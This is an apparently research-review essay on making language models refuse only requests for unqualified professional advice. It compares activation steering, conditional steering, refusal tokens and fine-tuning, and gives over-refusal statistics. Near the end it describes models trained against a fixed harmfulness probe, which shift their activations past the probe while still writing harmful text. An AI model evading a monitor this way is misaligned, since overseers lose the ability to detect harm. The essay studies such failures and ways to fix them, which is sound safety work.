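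Some of the behaviours Bas and Novak tested also require knowledge that a single direction may not supply. For public figures, steering scored 51 out of 100, while telling the model whom to imitate scored 89. For personality traits, steering scored 91 and prompting 88. Prompts about Marie Curie may produce distinctive activations, but adding their average to the activations for another prompt doesn't necessarily give the model access to the details of Curie's life. A few behaviours like this, well separated but poorly steered, could hide a relationship between separation and steering success among the others.

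The choice of outcome and steering strengths probably matters at least as much as the missing spread, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. One could settle much of the question by calculating $d'$ and the SNR for Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours, then comparing them with the slope at low strengths and the judged text at each behaviour's best strength. The judged text matters more to a developer, because steering can raise the logit of a refusal without making the model refuse.

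### What a failed attempt can mean

If a model has no concept of unqualified advice, there is no direction to find. The difference of means will then reflect wording or chance, and better data or a different layer won't help. Steering can fail in much the same way when the model has the concept, so researchers have to rule out several other causes before concluding that the concept is missing.

One is that the model represents the concept non-linearly. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studied facts with one-token answers, such as the country whose capital is Paris. Billa tried to read the answers from intermediate layers in two ways. The logit lens applies the model's final output step directly to an intermediate activation, while the other method first passes the activation through a small trained neural network. In Gemma 2 2B, the network recovered every country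 at its best layer, but the logit lens recovered only 28%. Billa argues that adding a difference of means works when the logit lens can read the concept, and that a concept only the network can read needs a non-linear method.

Across 24 matched concepts and five models, the logit lens's best accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the effect of steering. But low accuracy doesn't reliably mean that steering will fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports tasks on which steering worked even though the logit lens couldn't recover the correct answer at any layer.

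Steering may also fail because it was applied at the wrong layer. Billa tried to change the answer "London" to "Paris" in two models. Steering at the middle layer, a common default, had no effect, but steering at a later layer worked in both. Tan and colleagues found that the best layer was similar across many of their datasets, but most of those datasets were about personas. A researcher who tried only one layer for professional advice couldn't conclude much from a failure.

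A poor dataset can make a clearly represented concept look weakly separated. Suppose the true group averages are 2 and −2, but 40% of the labels in each group are wrong. The measured averages become 0.4 and −0.4, so the difference shrinks from 4 to 0.8 although the model hasn't changed. This could easily happen with unqualified advice, because benchmarks disagree about which requests belong in the category. Tan and colleagues also suggest that a dataset may combine several behaviours that the model represents separately, as in the law and medicine example. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) likewise accept that disagreement between pairs could come from unsuitable training data as well as from a behaviour with no consistent direction.

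A direction that detects a concept well may still be the wrong one to add. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions at the same level of side effects and found that the best one for detecting a concept was not the best one for steering. In medical models, *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a question and the effect of steering on it (−0.002). This result compares individual questions, so it doesn't contradict the correlations between whole categories. The paper also found that about 88% of the signal that distinguished the two groups was shared with processing the model needed for the task, and that erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. This suggests that a direction for medical advice could be hard to separate from the knowledge needed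 to give it.

A model may also represent unqualified advice without connecting it to refusal, so researchers should measure whether it judges that a professional should be involved, as well as whether it refuses. They should also steer with a category known to work, using the same number of prompts and the same layers. If steering works for that category but still fails for unqualified advice after they have checked the labels and tested law and medicine separately, a missing concept becomes a much more likely explanation.

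## Steering a model to refuse one category

Steering that makes a model refuse the tenant's request B may also make it refuse everything else, which would make the model useless to a developer. To enforce a rule against unqualified advice, a developer has to trigger refusal and also select which requests trigger it. Steering can easily trigger refusal, at least in models that have already learned to refuse, but it is difficult to limit that refusal to the right requests.

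### Eleven refusal directions

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including unqualified advice. Some of the others were standard safety categories, such as hate speech and help with crimes. The rest covered requests a model might decline for other reasons, such as when the question is incomplete or assumes the model has a body.

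The advice prompts came from SORRY-Bench's domain of potentially unqualified advice, which also includes governance and dangerous machinery. For each category, the researchers took 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones, and calculated a direction as the difference between the two sets' mean activations. They did this in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B and in Qwen 7B Chat. In Gemma, they used the activation just before the reply begins, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations cluster by whether the model refuses. Each category's direction may therefore contain a large component of refusal itself.

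The directions in Gemma were clearly different from one another, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The advice direction was more similar than that to the directions for ordinary safety categories, at 0.80 for help with crimes and 0.75 for hate speech. Its lowest similarity, 0.43, was with a direction based on XSTest. Almost all the categories used the same pool of harmless prompts, which probably made the directions look more alike than separate pools would have.

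When Joad and colleagues recalculated the advice direction from different random samples of 32 prompts, the results had an average similarity of 0.98. Only 48 advice prompts were available, so any two samples would share about 21 prompts on average, which makes the high similarity weaker evidence of stability than it appears.

The advice direction could also reflect the topic of the prompts, as in the earlier law and cooking example. Joad and colleagues labelled the subject of every prompt that a model should decline and found that politics and law appeared in all 11 categories and health in ten, so topic alone probably doesn't explain the differences between categories. But the advice direction comes from comparing advice prompts with harmless prompts that weren't matched to them by subject.

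### The same push for every request

To test the directions, the researchers added each one to the activations while the models answered the same 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. With the advice direction, Gemma and Llama refused all the harmful prompts and Qwen refused 97%. All three models also refused every harmless prompt.

The direction was strong enough to trigger refusal almost every time, so the problem was selectivity. Steering adds the same vector to every request, and nothing in the procedure tells the model to refuse advice and answer the rest. In the signal detection model, it resembles adding a constant $c$ to every request's score:

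$$P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{disallowed}) = 1 - \Phi(t - c - d), \qquad P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{allowed}) = 1 - \Phi(t - c)$$

Steering with strength $c$ has the same effect as lowering the threshold $t$ by $c$, and doesn't change $d$, the gap between the two kinds of request. If $d = 2$ and $t = 3$, an unsteered model refuses 16% of disallowed requests and 0.1% of allowed ones. With $c = 2$, the rates are 84% and 16%, and with $c = 5$ they are nearly 100% and 98%. The difference between the rates is at most $2\Phi(d/2) - 1$ whatever the strength, or 68 percentage points when $d = 2$.

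The main results use steering strengths near saturation, which would hide any selectivity in the directions. An appendix gives results for Gemma at weaker strengths. Each cell below gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
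| Help with crimes | 95 / 22 | 98 / 66 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |

The advice direction looks much more useful at a strength of 10 than in the main results. Joad and colleagues say they looked for the smallest strength that produced at least 90% refusals on harmful prompts without too much over-refusal, so their reported strength of 100 for Gemma is odd.

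Even at the weaker settings, the advice direction caused the most over-refusal of the 11. The margin was two points at strength 10 and 16 points at strength 30. One possible reason, which the researchers didn't test, is that the advice prompts resemble ordinary requests more closely than prompts about crime do, so the direction contains more of what ordinary requests have in common.

Besides lowering the threshold for refusal, strong steering seems to make harmful and harmless requests harder for the model to tell apart. If the signal detection model were exactly right, the $d$ estimated from refusal rates would be the same at every strength. For the advice direction, it falls from about 2.1 at strength 10 to 1.1 at strength 30. These estimates are rough when refusal rates are close to 100%, but they fall for all the other directions too.

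The rates without steering are less clear. Joad and colleagues say they chose test prompts so that each unsteered model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Yet the appendix lists Llama's unsteered refusal rates as 44% for harmful prompts and 26% for harmless ones, and a small push towards refusal could hardly have reduced Gemma's over-refusal from 50% to 29%. It is therefore safer to compare the directions with one another than with the unsteered models. In Llama, all 11 directions had similar effects at a strength of 1, and the advice direction produced refusal rates of 58% and 31%.

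The test used the same mixed set of prompts for every direction, so the results don't show whether the advice direction affects requests for advice more than other requests, let alone whether it affects B more than A or C.

### A shared core and a tail of disclaimers

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study why such different directions have such similar effects. A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each category, they ranked Gemma's 16,384 features by how much more often they were active for harmful prompts that the model refused than for harmless prompts that it answered. They compared the top 1,000 features for each category at three layers.

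The paper reports that between 878 and 893 features appear in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. This can't be correct, because its pairwise comparisons include categories that share only 787, 767 and 731 features at the three layers, and all 11 lists can't share more features than any two of them do. The lists still overlap heavily, but some of the overlap may be padding, since only a small fraction of the features are active for any one prompt. If fewer than 1,000 features responded more to refused prompts, the rest of each list would be close to arbitrary and could easily be the same every time.

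The researchers describe the result as a core of shared refusal features with a long tail of specialised ones, such as those for repeated legal disclaimers. Only four to seven features per layer were unique to the advice list. A feature that GPT-4 first labelled "Personalized professional advice" appeared under requests that treat the model as human, and GPT-4 later relabelled it as being about stock picks with a deadline. Gemma may therefore have advice-related features that don't match the benchmark's category.

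The researchers steered Gemma with the average direction of the top ten advice features. At the highest strength, Gemma refused 97% of harmful prompts and 86% of harmless ones. Isolating a few features barely improved selectivity, which isn't surprising because the features were chosen for distinguishing refused prompts from answered ones.

The directions did affect how the model refused. When the model was steered with the advice direction and asked how to steal money from an old lady, it called this illegal and unethical, then added, "I am not a lawyer, and I cannot provide legal advice." Refusals with such disclaimers still used the language of harm. A judge model classified all 25 of Gemma's refusals under this direction as based on safety or ethics, although it had no option for refusals based on a lack of professional qualifications.

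Projecting out the advice direction made each of the three models answer at most 20% of the harmful prompts it had refused, so most refusals don't depend on that direction. With a general safety direction projected out, Gemma still refused only 6% of the 47 advice prompts it had originally refused, compared with 45% of requests that treated it as human. Gemma therefore seems to use largely the same mechanism to refuse advice requests as to refuse other unsafe requests. A developer probably only has to connect the right requests to that mechanism, rather than build a separate one for advice.

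In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) separated the wording of a refusal from the decision to refuse. They used prompts that Gemma 2 9B already declined, such as requests for its system prompt (a developer's hidden instructions to the model). They added a direction calculated from harmful and neutral prompts, and counted phrases such as "dangerous", "illegal" and "I cannot provide".

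The rate rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens as the steering strength increased, while random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but it stopped talking about being a language model and began to describe the request as harmful. The reverse effect was much weaker. Adding a direction for questions about the model itself to harmful prompts raised the rate of phrases like "as an AI" only from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens.

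The experiment used ten prompts per condition, and the count included standard refusal phrases as well as words about danger, so the size of the change is uncertain. The experiment also didn't include professional advice. But it supports Joad and colleagues' finding that a category direction can influence the explanation more than the decision. That is a good reason not to judge steering by the wording of the model's responses, since a model that says it isn't a lawyer may have no representation of when a lawyer is needed.

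### Adding a condition

*Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) presents CAST, a method for making a model refuse selectively. It uses one vector to trigger refusal and another to determine when to trigger it.

To make the refusal vector, they combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 pairs of openings, one refusing ("Sorry I can't") and one complying ("Sure! Let me"). They recorded the model's activations at these openings and extracted the direction that best captured the variation between them. Because the refusing and complying openings were paired with the same instructions, the vector should represent refusal and very little about the topic.

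To make a condition vector, they applied the same method to prompts inside and outside a category, averaging the activations over all the tokens. They then searched over layers and thresholds for the combination that best separated the two groups.

When a new prompt arrives, the method checks it once:

$$h' = h + f\big(\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h)\big)\,\alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ is the refusal vector, $\alpha$ is its strength, and $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ along the condition vector $c$. If the cosine similarity is on the chosen side of the threshold, the function $f$ is 1 and the method adds the refusal vector throughout the response. Otherwise, $f$ is 0 and the model runs as usual.

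Lee and colleagues first used a condition vector for harmful prompts in general. They tested it on 450 harmful prompts based on SORRY-Bench and 500 harmless ones from Alpaca. The table shows the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts for four of the seven models.

| Model | No steering | Refusal vector always added | Refusal vector added on condition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19 / 1 | 98 / 92 | 83 / 2 |
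| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 46 / 0 | 100 / 96 | 91 / 2 |
| Zephyr Beta | 36 / 0 | 99 / 95 | 88 / 7 |
| Danube 3 Chat | 46 / 1 | 77 / 46 | 70 / 2 |

Adding the refusal vector to every prompt reproduced the problem that Joad and colleagues found. The condition removed nearly all the over-refusal but modestly reduced refusals of harmful prompts. Since the refusal vector was the same in both cases, the improvement came entirely from the condition. *PatchBench* (2026), which measures the side effects of interventions on activations, likewise uses the same refusal vector and strength for both methods.

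The condition works like a probe, so it can also pick up differences in style and subject between SORRY-Bench and Alpaca. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that, with CAST, every model it tested scored 0% on two sets of maths problems, which are unlike the prompts in either dataset. In Llama 3.1 8B, most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so CAST made the model refuse them.

A condition can also fail to trigger. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that CAST often left toxic text unchanged in Gemma 2 2B because it seldom applied any steering. CAST worked better in Qwen 2.5 7B than in the 1.5B version, perhaps because larger models represent the condition more clearly. A stronger refusal vector wouldn't help in such cases, since the vector has no effect until the condition is met.

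### Legal topics and legal advice

Lee and colleagues also made condition vectors for five narrower categories, including "legal opinion" and "health consultation". They used GPT-4o to rewrite ordinary prompts so that each mentioned one of the categories, with 700 prompts per category for training and 500 for testing. For example, a request for three adjectives that describe a day became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in the legal version and a request for three factors that affect digestive well-being in the health version.

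They report that the method could make Hermes 2 Pro refuse one chosen category and still answer others. Llama 3.1 8B already refused prompts about crime and hate speech, and they made it refuse legal and health prompts too, while it still answered ordinary ones. They present these results as charts of refusal rates.

The refusal rates for legal prompts may be too high. Lee and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any of a list of words that included "illegal", "violation" and "consequences". A good summary of copyright law could easily contain all three. The list also included "harm", so some answers about health would be wrongly counted as refusals too.

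The larger difficulty is that the legal category includes requests that a rule against unqualified advice allows. All the versions of a prompt have similar sentence structure, which is good practice and leaves topic as the main difference between them. But a request for three aspects of copyright law is a request for general information, like request A. A condition that correctly detects these legal prompts would make the model refuse the tenant's question about the usual deadline for an appeal.

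An invented example shows what a better condition would need. Suppose activations have three numbers, for legal topic, tailoring and a professional's involvement. For a condition vector $c$, CAST's similarity works out as

$$\text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) = \frac{|c \cdot h|}{\|c\|\,\|h\|}$$

The table compares a topic vector, (1, 0, 0), with a policy vector, (0, 1, −1). The score along the policy vector rises with tailoring and falls when a professional is involved.

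| Request | Activation | Similarity with the topic vector | Similarity with the policy vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, tenant's general question | (5, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |
| B, tenant's own case | (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| C, lawyer's request about the case | (5, 1, 1) | 0.96 | 0 |
| D, lawyer's general question | (5, 0, 1) | 0.98 | 0.14 |

With a threshold of 0.9 on the topic vector, the model would refuse all four requests. With a threshold of 0.07 on the policy vector, it would refuse B and answer A and C, as the rule requires, but it would also refuse D, the lawyer's general question. The formula takes the absolute value of the match, so a tailored request with no professional gets the same score as a general request with one. Lee and colleagues apply another function to the projection in practice, but it doesn't change the result here. A developer could fix this by keeping the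 sign, which would give B a score of 0.14 and D −0.14.

No formula can recover a distinction that the model doesn't make. If the model barely represents the lawyer's role, C's activation might be (5, 1, 0.05). Its similarity to the policy vector would then be 0.132, compared with 0.139 for B, and ordinary variation between prompts would be much larger than that difference. More examples might not help much. Lee and colleagues found that performance soon levelled off as they added training prompts, and suggested that performance depends more on how well the model represents the concept and how well the examples capture it.

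They might also have searched the wrong layers for this distinction. They covered only the first half of each model's layers and chose layers 4 to 6 for the legal condition and 3 to 8 for the health condition. Howard and colleagues' results suggest that vocabulary is enough to identify a topic that early, but tailoring may only become clear in later layers.

Legal prompts were fairly difficult to distinguish even as a topic. Lee and colleagues reversed some conditions so that a model would answer only one category and refuse everything else. The reversed condition was less effective at refusing other prompts for legal than for hate speech. In general, the method worked better for categories with more distinctive wording. Separating B from C would be much harder, because the two requests can share nearly all their words.

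A developer could build a condition from matched versions of A, B, C and D and test it on new scenarios, as with the probe proposed earlier. If the condition worked, the model would already contain the distinction, and CAST would connect that distinction to refusal without changing the weights. CAST cannot create the distinction if the model lacks it.

### Steering towards safe answers

Some versions of OpenAI's rule on professional advice call for a general answer with a disclaimer instead of a refusal. A method for steering towards safe answers might suit such a rule better than CAST. Ghosh, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Yet Effective Method for Non-Refusing Context Relevant Fine-grained Safety Steering*, propose one, called SafeSteer. For each harm category $i$, they average the activations for safe and unsafe texts and subtract:

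$$\omega_i = \text{mean}(\text{safe}) - \text{mean}(\text{unsafe}_i)$$

Adding $\omega_i$ should move the model away from that category's unsafe content while keeping the response on topic. For example, when asked for insults for a pale person, a steered model suggested telling a friend to get some sunlight.

Ghosh and colleagues tested three categories from each of two datasets. The categories included physical harm, hate speech and child abuse. One of the datasets was CatQA, but they did not test its category for tailored financial advice. Steering Llama 3 8B reduced the share of unsafe responses in the three CatQA categories from 80–92.5% to zero. Coherence scores, on a scale of roughly 0 to 4, also fell from 2.5–3.0 to 1.4–2.0, so some responses may have been safe only because they made little sense.

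In Llama 2 7B, the effect of steering depended heavily on the choice of safe texts. When Ghosh and colleagues used harmless counterparts written for each category, unsafe responses about physical harm fell from 80% to 55%. With general Alpaca instructions as the safe texts, they fell to zero, probably because the extra differences in topic and style made the difference of means larger and the steering stronger. General instructions are fine for a developer who only wants less harmful output. Only the matched texts isolate a policy boundary, though, and they reduced unsafe responses less in this model.

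The method assumes, as Ghosh and colleagues state, that by the end of pretraining and instruction tuning the model "has learned enough information about safety" for steering to guide it towards safe outputs. This assumption is reasonable for hate speech or child abuse but uncertain for professional advice. A model could have learned a great deal about safety without learning that a developer wants it to answer C and not B.

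One of their refinements would make this problem worse. To reduce noise, they discard the half of the pairs with the smallest differences in activation, because the model may not be separating harm from content in those pairs. If they did this with B and C, the discarded pairs would include those where the model had most trouble recognising the lawyer's role. The remaining pairs might differ more for incidental reasons, such as length or vocabulary.

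Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption doesn't hold equally well for every model. Steering Llama 2 7B with its own vectors gave poor helpfulness and coherence, which they blamed on activations that weren't representative enough. They got better results using vectors from Llama 2 7B Chat, which had extensive safety training. The paper sometimes calls the weaker model "Instruct" but links to the base version, so the difference may partly reflect what safety training adds to a base model.

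Steering can also weaken a model's other safeguards, so a developer would have to retest them after adding any vector. A developer could borrow a vector for professional advice only from a related model that had already learned to distinguish B from C. If no such model exists, the developer has to train their own model to make the distinction.

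## Fine-tuning a model to refuse one category

Fine-tuning can teach a model a distinction that steering can't, because it changes the weights that produce the activations. A model that barely separates a tenant's request for tailored advice (request B) from the same request from a lawyer (request C) could learn to represent the difference. But several rules usually fit the same training examples, and the model may learn a simpler one than the developer intended.

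### How examples can create a distinction

An invented model with three weights shows what training can change. Let $p$ be 1 if a request mentions that a professional will review the answer, and 0 otherwise. An early layer writes $gp$ into the activation, and a later layer turns it into a probability of refusal:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(z), \qquad z = b - w\,g\,p$$

The weight $g$ sets how strongly the activation represents the professional's involvement, $w$ sets how much refusal depends on it, and $b$ is the model's general tendency to refuse. The activations for B and C differ by $g$. If $g = 0.05$, $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, the model refuses B 50% of the time and C 49% of the time.

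The developer now trains the model to answer C. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error:

$$\Delta g = \eta\,\sigma(z)\,w, \qquad \Delta w = \eta\,\sigma(z)\,g$$

With a step size $\eta$ of 0.1, one step raises $g$ from 0.05 to about 0.10 and barely changes $w$, so training strengthens a weak distinction. If $g$ had started at 0, the same step would have raised it to 0.05, creating a distinction that the activations lacked. If $g$ had started at 1 and $w$ at 0.05, almost all the change would have gone into $w$, connecting an existing distinction to refusal. The developer uses the same example in all three cases, so the kind of learning depends on the model's starting point.

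The training set must include the example, though. If it contains only B, $p$ is always 0, so $g$ and $w$ never change. Training can then reduce the error only by raising $b$, which teaches the model to refuse more of everything.

### Shortcuts that fit the training data

Ordinary allowed requests keep the model from refusing everything, but they don't teach it where the policy boundary is. Each row of the table describes a training set with many versions of B, which the model should refuse, and many allowed requests about cooking and travel, some tailored to the user. The rows differ in which allowed legal requests the developer adds. D is the lawyer's general question.

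| Allowed legal requests in training | A simple rule that fits | Wrongly refused afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Refuse legal requests | A, C and D |
| A | Refuse tailored legal requests | C |
| C | Refuse legal requests unless a professional is involved | A |
| A and C | Refuse tailored legal requests unless a professional is involved | None |

The correct rule is simple. A request gets one point for being about law and one for being tailored, and loses one if a professional is involved. B scores 2, while A, C and a tailored request for a cake recipe each score 1, so a threshold of 1.5 separates B from the others. Training pushes the model to learn all three parts of the rule only if the examples require them, so near misses such as A and C matter more than another thousand recipe requests.

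The number of near misses matters too. If a model can't distinguish B from C at all, the training error is lowest when it refuses both at a rate equal to B's share of the examples:

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \frac{n_B}{n_B + n_C}$$

With 256 versions of B and 10 of C, that rate is 96%, and the model looks well trained when tested only on B. With 256 of each, the rate is 50%. The model could eliminate the remaining error by learning the difference between B and C. Measured by cross-entropy, the usual training loss, that error totals about 43 in the first case and 355 in the second, so the balanced set puts about eight times as much pressure on the weights to represent who is asking.

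*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows how easily models learn shortcuts from refusals. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. In such datasets, the response to a harmful request usually combines a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that", with a reason. They trained separate copies of each model on the statement alone, the reason alone, or both. They also compared reasons that named the requested act with generic ones. The table shows the percentage of test requests that Llama 3.1 8B answered.

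| Responses in training | Harmful: AdvBench | Harmful: MaliciousInstruct | Harmless: XSTest | Harmless: OKTest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement and reason | 2 | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| Statement only | 3 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| Reason only | 2 | 6 | 71 | 60 |
| Generic reason only | 3 | 2 | 66 | 60 |
| Specific reason only | 4 | 5 | 80 | 72 |

With only 256 safety examples, a base model learned to decline nearly every harmful request in AdvBench. This probably worked because pretraining had already taught it to represent harm, so training only had to connect harm to refusal. Pretraining may not teach a model to represent unqualified advice as well. After this training, the model also did not fully answer most of the harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to blow up a balloon. The safety examples were all harmful requests, so they included few, if any, requests like these.

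Removing the stock statement helped considerably. Kim and Kim also checked which words most affected the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response. These were alarming words in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts for the model trained on statements and reasons, but in none for the model trained on reasons alone. Even a neutral opening reduced the share of XSTest prompts answered, which fell from 71% to 44% when every reason in the safety examples began with "Thank you for asking!" An opening that appears only after harmful requests acts as a label for them, regardless of its meaning.

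To test whether the model attached refusal to particular words, the researchers trained five models, each with the statement added only to training examples containing one keyword, such as "steal" or "shoot". Each model then answered fewer harmless questions containing its own keyword. The share fell from 88% to 72% for "shoot" and from 82% to 76% for "kill". With 50 questions per keyword, these are drops of eight and three questions, so the smaller drops could be due to chance. The share fell most for "money", from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% in all four models trained with the other keywords, so much of that drop was not specific to the keyword.

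Part of the effect may come from the model copying a pattern of cautious openings rather than learning a concept. Kim and Kim got similar results without changing any weights, by putting a few sample conversations in a base model's prompt. Llama then answered 81% of the XSTest prompts after samples with reasons alone and 52% after samples with both parts. A model can copy cautious openings from its prompt, and fine-tuning may reinforce the same tendency.

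### A token for each kind of refusal

A method from 2024 lets a developer adjust refusals after fine-tuning. The developer adds a special refusal token to the vocabulary and puts it at the start of every refusal in the training data. The training data can also include contrast examples, which are allowed requests that resemble the refused ones. After training, the model assigns the token a probability before it writes its answer. The developer chooses a threshold $\tau$, and the model refuses when

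$$P(\text{refusal token} \mid \text{request}) > \tau$$

With a separate token for each kind of refusal, each category can have its own threshold. Without retraining the model, a developer could try many thresholds on a validation set and keep the one that gives an acceptable rate of false refusals. In the original experiments, adding the token also improved the F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false refusals, even without adjusting thresholds.

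In the signal detection model, changing $\tau$ moves the threshold $t$ but not the gap $d$. If the token's probability is 0.60 for a typical B and 0.58 for a typical C, no threshold will reliably separate them. Only the training examples can widen that gap, so a separate token for unqualified advice would be useful mainly if the contrast examples included requests like A and C. Kim and Kim's results are another reason to include them, because a refusal token is a fixed opening that otherwise appears only after requests the model should refuse.

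Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, examined a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through this training. Its checkpoint name suggests that the training used several refusal tokens and contrast examples. They found that the categories had separable directions in the residual stream, and used these to steer the model towards refusal when a probe classified a request as harmful and away from refusal when it did not. This increased refusals of harmful requests and reduced refusals of harmless ones on several benchmarks. A learned combination of the category directions also worked in other models with the same architecture, without further training.

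Alagharu and colleagues say that refusal-token training "induces" the directions. To show this, they would have to look for the same directions in the model before the training, and the project's published summary reports no such comparison. Another problem is that their code appends the category's refusal token to each prompt before recording activations. A different final token would change the activations even in a network with random weights. If the directions come from those final tokens, their separability shows that the model can represent which label it has received, which is much easier than inferring the label from a request.

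The example categories are violence, illegal activity and self-harm, all of which a base model probably already represents as harmful. The improvement in refusals is therefore better evidence that the method is useful than that the training created new concepts. It also doesn't show whether the method would work for unqualified advice.

### Refusals for safety and for lack of knowledge

A model can decline because a request is unsafe or because it doesn't know the answer. Refusing to give unqualified advice resembles both, since the policy exists to prevent harm but "I am not a lawyer" sounds more like an admission of ignorance. If models handle the two kinds of refusal in the same way internally, a developer may not have to choose between them when writing training responses.

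*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of refusal using 213 matched sets of four prompts. One template asks how to find a phone number. The knowledge version asks for the number of someone or something that doesn't exist, while the safety version asks about a real, sensitive target. Each version has an allowed counterpart with a different target and nearly the same wording.

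The researchers used instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and fine-tuned a second copy of each on both safety refusals and knowledge refusals. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' general ability and factual accuracy, while teaching knowledge refusals first preserved both. A developer who adds an advice rule to a finished chat model should retest it on ordinary questions, even if the new refusals work.

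For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues took the difference of means between the refused and allowed prompts. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most alike, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. The researchers then split each direction into a part shared by both kinds of refusal and a part specific to one. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95, and the specific part 0.32 to 0.39. These figures sound like further evidence, but they follow from the cosine similarity $c$. For two directions of length one, the lengths have to be

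$$\text{shared} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}, \qquad \text{specific} = \sqrt{\frac{1-c}{2}}$$

A similarity of 0.75 gives 0.94 for the shared part and 0.35 for the specific part. Probes provide more independent support. Probes trained on the shared part beat a shuffled-label control by about 0.45 in AUROC, compared with 0.11 for those trained on the specific part.

A probe trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy. Accuracy was only 58% to 63% when a probe trained on knowledge refusals classified the safety prompts. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals contain more of the shared signal. But the knowledge probes may have learned to detect invented names, which wouldn't help them with real targets. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, so a knowledge probe could rank the safety prompts fairly well and still misclassify many of them.

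Fine-tuning slightly reduced the similarity between the two directions in all three model families, for example from 0.79 to 0.75 in Llama. The shared direction was already present in the ordinary instruction-tuned models, so the extra training didn't create it. The experiment didn't include a base model, so it can't show when the direction first appeared.

"Regulated guidance" is one of the dataset's 20 topics, which would average about 11 sets each. Son and colleagues pooled the topics for their main results. They kept a set only if all six models refused the prompts they should refuse and answered the ones they should answer. Like Park and colleagues' filter, this rule would exclude most requests like B. Still, the results support the idea that models reuse one mechanism for different kinds of refusal, which Joad and colleagues also found when they steered Gemma.

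### Training against a probe

A developer can also use the model's activations as the training signal, by penalising the model whenever a probe detects something harmful in them. Wehner and Fritz (2025) note in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* that probes can detect undesirable behaviour that is hard to identify from a model's output alone. However, training against a probe may stop it from detecting the behaviour without changing the behaviour itself.

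*Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, reports exactly this failure. The experiments started from instruction-tuned models that didn't refuse, either because someone had removed their refusal direction or because they had never learned to. In outline, the training minimised

$$L = \text{harm score from the probe} + \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}$$

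where $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With a fixed probe, the models stayed useful but their output remained largely harmful. Training had shifted the activations across the probe's boundary while the model continued to encode harm.

Suppose activations for harmful text average 4 along the probe's direction, those for harmless text average 0, and the probe's boundary is at 2. If training subtracts 3 from every activation along that direction, the averages become 1 and −3. The probe now labels nearly all the text harmless, but the averages are still 4 apart and the model can write the same text as before.

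The remedy was to keep retraining the probe as the model trained, either by updating it or by starting from scratch at every step. In the example, a new probe would put its boundary at −1, halfway between the shifted averages, and the harmful text would again be on the wrong side. Shifting everything no longer works, so the model presumably has to change what it writes. Both kinds of retraining substantially reduced harmful compliance and made the model modestly less useful. A newly fitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless activations at every layer.

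The retrained models rarely refused outright. They interpreted harmful requests as harmless ones or changed the subject to something harmless and unrelated. Changing the subject would help nobody, but reinterpreting the request could suit a policy that favours general information over refusal. A model that treated B as A would explain how appeals work without telling the tenant what to do.

This method needs a probe that can detect the harm before training begins. The models in these experiments didn't refuse, but they encoded harm well enough for a probe to find it, so training could connect that encoding to their output. A probe for unqualified advice with an AUROC of 0.53 would do little better than guessing. Training against it would discourage answers to the lawyer almost as strongly as answers to the tenant. A probe that detected legal vocabulary would be worse, because training against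 it would teach the model to avoid law altogether.

Retraining the probe can't fix this, since each new probe uses the same activations. A developer could first use labelled versions of A, B, C and D to create the distinction, and then use a probe to strengthen its effect on the output, but creating the distinction is the difficult part, and the probe doesn't help with that.

### How far narrow training spreads

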